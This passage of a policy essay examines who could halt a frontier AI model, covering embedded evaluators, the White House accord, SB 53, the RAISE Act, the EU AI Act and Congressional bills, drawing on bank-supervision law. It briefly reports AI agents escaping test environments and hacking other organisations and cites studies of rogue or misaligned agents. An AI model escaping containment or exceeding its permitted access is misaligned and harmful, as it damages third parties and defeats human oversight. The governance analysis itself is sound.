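The findings need to be in writing because an independent reviewer can also be too lenient. IndyMac's supervisor, for instance, approved the backdating without asking for documents. A reviewer who must publish the evidence and explain any doubts takes a greater personal risk by approving a weak case. Some details could help attackers and should stay secret, but another qualified reviewer could still check them.

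Lifting a halt should also require stronger evidence than starting it did. In the invented example, 90 of the 140 flagged models would pass a second test of the same quality, and 4 or 5 of those would be dangerous. That is about 5 percent, the same share as among all the models before testing, so the second result only offsets the first. A reviewer should therefore ask for better evidence about the model, or for proof that the safeguards withstand serious attacks.

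Reviewers might be too cautious, because they would be blamed if they cleared a model that caused a disaster but get little credit if they cleared a useful one. A temporary halt could then become a ban that nobody had openly decided to impose, and developers would have good grounds to demand the rule's repeal. Setting a deadline for the review and requiring written reasons for refusals as well as approvals would reduce this risk. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the case could pass to another reviewer while the halt continued.

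Reviewers should still be able to use judgement when the trigger misses a danger. An AI rule could copy the one-way discretion in the 1991 banking law by letting a reviewer halt a model that is below the threshold, but requiring written findings to lift a halt on a model that is above it.

The developer could still avoid the halt by keeping a model's score below the line, so outsiders would have to run the test or watch it closely. A stricter rule would prevent this by holding back every new frontier model until a reviewer cleared it. OpenAI similarly proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it did not propose requiring an outsider's approval. On the invented figures, the stricter rule would delay 950 harmless models in every thousand, instead of 95. Developers might tolerate a two-week review, but a wait of several months would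 give them all a reason to oppose the rule.

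## Who could make a developer stop?

If only an outsider can lift a halt, that outsider must be able to see the test results and keep the model halted, and must be hard for the company or a politician to overrule. The table compares the main candidates as of early December 2026.

| Body | What it can see | Can it stop a model? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The test results | No, it only recommends | The chief executive or a delegate |
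| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reports it demands from the company | Yes, before release | The board it belongs to |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Briefings and outside reviews | Not directly | Founders and employees, voting together |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | No | Anthropic can remove evidence from its reports |
| California's attorney general | Published documents and whatever an investigation finds | No, but can seek fines | The courts |
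| European Commission | Whatever it demands from the developer | Yes, in the EU market | The EU's courts |
| US Commerce Department | Results of tests before release | It did so once, in June 2026 | The president and the courts |

### Boards, trustees and staff

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group knows the most about a new model's dangers, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the Preparedness Framework suggests. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release.

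One committee at OpenAI can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. But it does not have to use this power, whatever the test results, and it depends on managers and staff to report problems. It is less clear whether the committee could also stop training or internal use.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient one. But the trust can't veto a release, even if the review is damning. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect a majority of its directors over time, so the trust's strongest response is to change who runs the company, which would take much longer than a launch.

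Employees can't order a halt either, but they can report concerns to someone who can. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and added a way for staff to ask informally about possible ones. The policy requires many judgement calls, and the informal route lets an employee who is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold raise the matter without accusing anyone. However, version 3.0 of the policy has fewer rules than before, so there are fewer possible breaches to report.

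### Evaluators who can publish but not block

Outside evaluators gained much better access to developers during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could go rogue.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR later considered unpublished evidence from Anthropic, including an internal review of the report.

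The terms of these reviews mattered as much as the access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the review came out with its conclusions unchanged. But when a company holds a veto, readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company has suppressed an unfavourable one.

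Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's embedded team. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. It compared the arrangement to the way bank supervisors station examiners inside large banks.

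METR has access like a bank examiner's, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can close the bank. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell Anthropic and then the public. It can't keep a model halted, and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

For its first reports from inside Anthropic, METR spent eleven weeks at the company with a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

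In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. No outsider had previously been so well placed to dispute a developer's reading of its own threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. METR's best estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was also about double, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and it attributed only part of the speed-up to AI. With a range that wide, a developer and an evaluator could honestly disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, and currently the developer decides.

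Readers couldn't judge the dispute for themselves. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential material, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, which is a respectable reason. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Still, the public had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is a smaller improvement than the phrase "independent assessment" suggests.

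OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it reserved the right to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported.

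### The White House accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which will bring auditors into more companies. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

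These dates are not legally binding, and the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also haven't settled which "key areas" their controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the two have agreed on what to audit.

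Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord could still produce useful information about companies that had no outside auditor before, but the auditor works for the company and can't make it stop.

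### What the law does about a broken or rewritten policy

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn a voluntary safety policy into a legal document. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce severe risks, whatever their policies contain.

| Law | If the developer ignores its policy | If the developer rewrites its policy |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Lawful, but it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
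| New York, RAISE Act | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Lawful, with similar duties to publish |
| EU AI Act | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model | The duty to reduce severe risks remains |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Only the attorney general can seek fines for violations, and nobody can use the law to order a halt.

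OpenAI earned about $1 million every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so a penalty of that size would matter less to it than a public finding that it had broken its word. Such a finding could lose it customers and lead to tougher laws.

The law also lets a developer decide how much to promise, so a company can reduce its risk of enforcement by California by keeping its strictest commitments out of the framework it writes to satisfy the law. OpenAI's legal framework has no halt clause for development. Its separate Preparedness Framework does, but OpenAI says in the legal framework that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond its legal duties. If OpenAI ignored the halt clause, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary promise.

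New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York will at least have a specialised office to oversee developers, within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers.

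Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for going beyond both state laws. It would require regular risk reports, and a published review by at least one qualified independent evaluator.

The European Commission is the only body in the table with clear statutory power to take a model off the market because of its risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Many developers have also signed an EU code of practice that requires them to assess whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed.

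The fines are large but may not be enough to make a developer stop. In the earlier worked example, a company would halt only if the penalty for continuing exceeded $6 billion. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed that only for a company with turnover above $200 billion. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue implies about $27 billion a year. Losing the European market would hurt more, but a company could still train and use the model in the United States, or sell it elsewhere.

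Neither state appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026, and New York can't yet do so. The Commission may act first. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission can use its strongest powers only once a model reaches the market, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved had done so.

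### A government halt without a threshold

The US Commerce Department has already suspended a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, without any of these laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as approval before release in all but name.

The order shows that an American official can overrule a developer within days. But if officials can stop a model on national security grounds without a published threshold, they can also allow a dangerous one, and nobody outside the government would have a rule to check the decision against.

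### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill to create uniform national rules, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

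Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use, where the public is least likely to notice a halt. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve.

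Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but the standards and most of the testing system would not exist yet.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. In September, Senator John Kennedy announced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. Congress had no timetable at the time for voting on it or on two other Senate proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

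### What the developers ask for

Amodei spent years supporting laws that mainly required companies to disclose information. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that little else had seemed politically possible, and that disclosure laws were not enough. He called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

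In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of progress. The government could block a model if its abilities reached a dangerous level without matching safety measures. This resembles Anthropic's original 2023 policy, except that the government would enforce it instead of the company.

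OpenAI's leaders also want common rules. Hashim and colleagues describe the November essay by Altman and Brockman as a call for standards to keep people in control. OpenAI's own framework allows it to relax safeguards because a rival has none, and a shared threshold would remove that excuse. But companies that applied the threshold to themselves would still decide whether they had crossed it.

### Objections

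Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Large developers can afford evaluators, audits and long delays that might put a new competitor out of business. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as the original FRONTIER Act partly did. But a cheap model from a small company could eventually be dangerous too.

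Regulators can also become too close to the firms they supervise, as the Bank Board did with the thrifts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects AI companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and warns that few institutions could resist. Auditors whom the company hires and can replace are especially vulnerable to this pressure. Government evaluators are less vulnerable, but may hope to work for the company later.

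Competition with China is the objection most likely to sway Congress. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. AI Futures Project replies that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, since they copy the outputs of American models and sometimes steal the methods behind them. This is plausible, but American limits would not hold back a determined rival indefinitely. The objection is therefore stronger against a long halt than against a review lasting a few weeks.

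The hardest objection to answer is that measurements of risk are weak. AI Futures Project's preferred system would have outside assessors estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and forbid any company to exceed a limit such as 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. Tests that can't distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk are far too crude for enforcing such a limit. AI Futures Project recognises that such subjective estimates would also let a hostile government punish a company it disliked.

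It also suggests simpler rules. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving customers, or do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without deciding how dangerous a model was. But a company might relabel its research as customer service, and because neither rule would stop a particular model that turned out to be dangerous, such rules are better suited to slowing development than to halting it.

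### Would the regulator have to act?

Giving someone the power to block a model doesn't oblige them to use that power, as the Bank Board's record shows. The 1991 law imposed duties on the supervisor as well as the bank, while the AI proposals focus on the developer's duties.

One way to compare them is by what would happen if the responsible official did nothing. The entries for the three bills follow Hashim and colleagues' descriptions.

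| Rule | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|
| The 1991 bank law, at the lowest capital level | The official breaks the law after 90 days |
| Mandatory CAISI testing with a deadline | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer may release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer may release a model that meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The developer may not release the model |
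| A fixed waiting period, as Amodei suggests | The wait runs to its end |

A proposed federal framework would require CAISI to test each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if the tests weren't finished by the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a developer would gain from a slow or underfunded regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the framework in June, concluding that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. By contrast, a deadline in bank law requires a supervisor who runs out of time to close the bank.

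The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would give officials the most room not to act. An official who had doubts about a popular model could let the release go ahead without signing anything, and that choice would be difficult to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A statute can overcome that presumption by telling the agency when it must act. If Congress wrote that the secretary "shall" block a model that fails a specified test, instead of "may", a refusal to block it would be much easier to challenge.

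The MONITOR Act makes inaction safer, because a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The regulator could still approve a weak application, and an official who had to approve every important product of a trillion-dollar company would face great pressure to be lenient. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would help, and so would requiring a second agency to agree, as bank law does with the FDIC. The FDIC has a reason to be strict because its fund pays when banks fail. No AI agency would have to pay for a disaster, so Congress would have to find a second agency with some other reason to be strict, perhaps one responsible for public health or for defending computer networks.

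A fixed waiting period leaves the regulator the least discretion. Disputes would shift to which models it covers, and officials could still be lenient in deciding that, but they couldn't shorten the wait for a favoured company.

The review that bank law requires after a bank fails would need the most adaptation. Lessons from one bank's collapse can improve the supervision of thousands of others, but lessons from an AI catastrophe might come too late. Congress could instead require an investigation after a smaller incident, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, and have the inspector examine what the regulator knew as well as what the company did. Under bank law's six-month limit, a report on the regulator's part in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would be due in January 2027.
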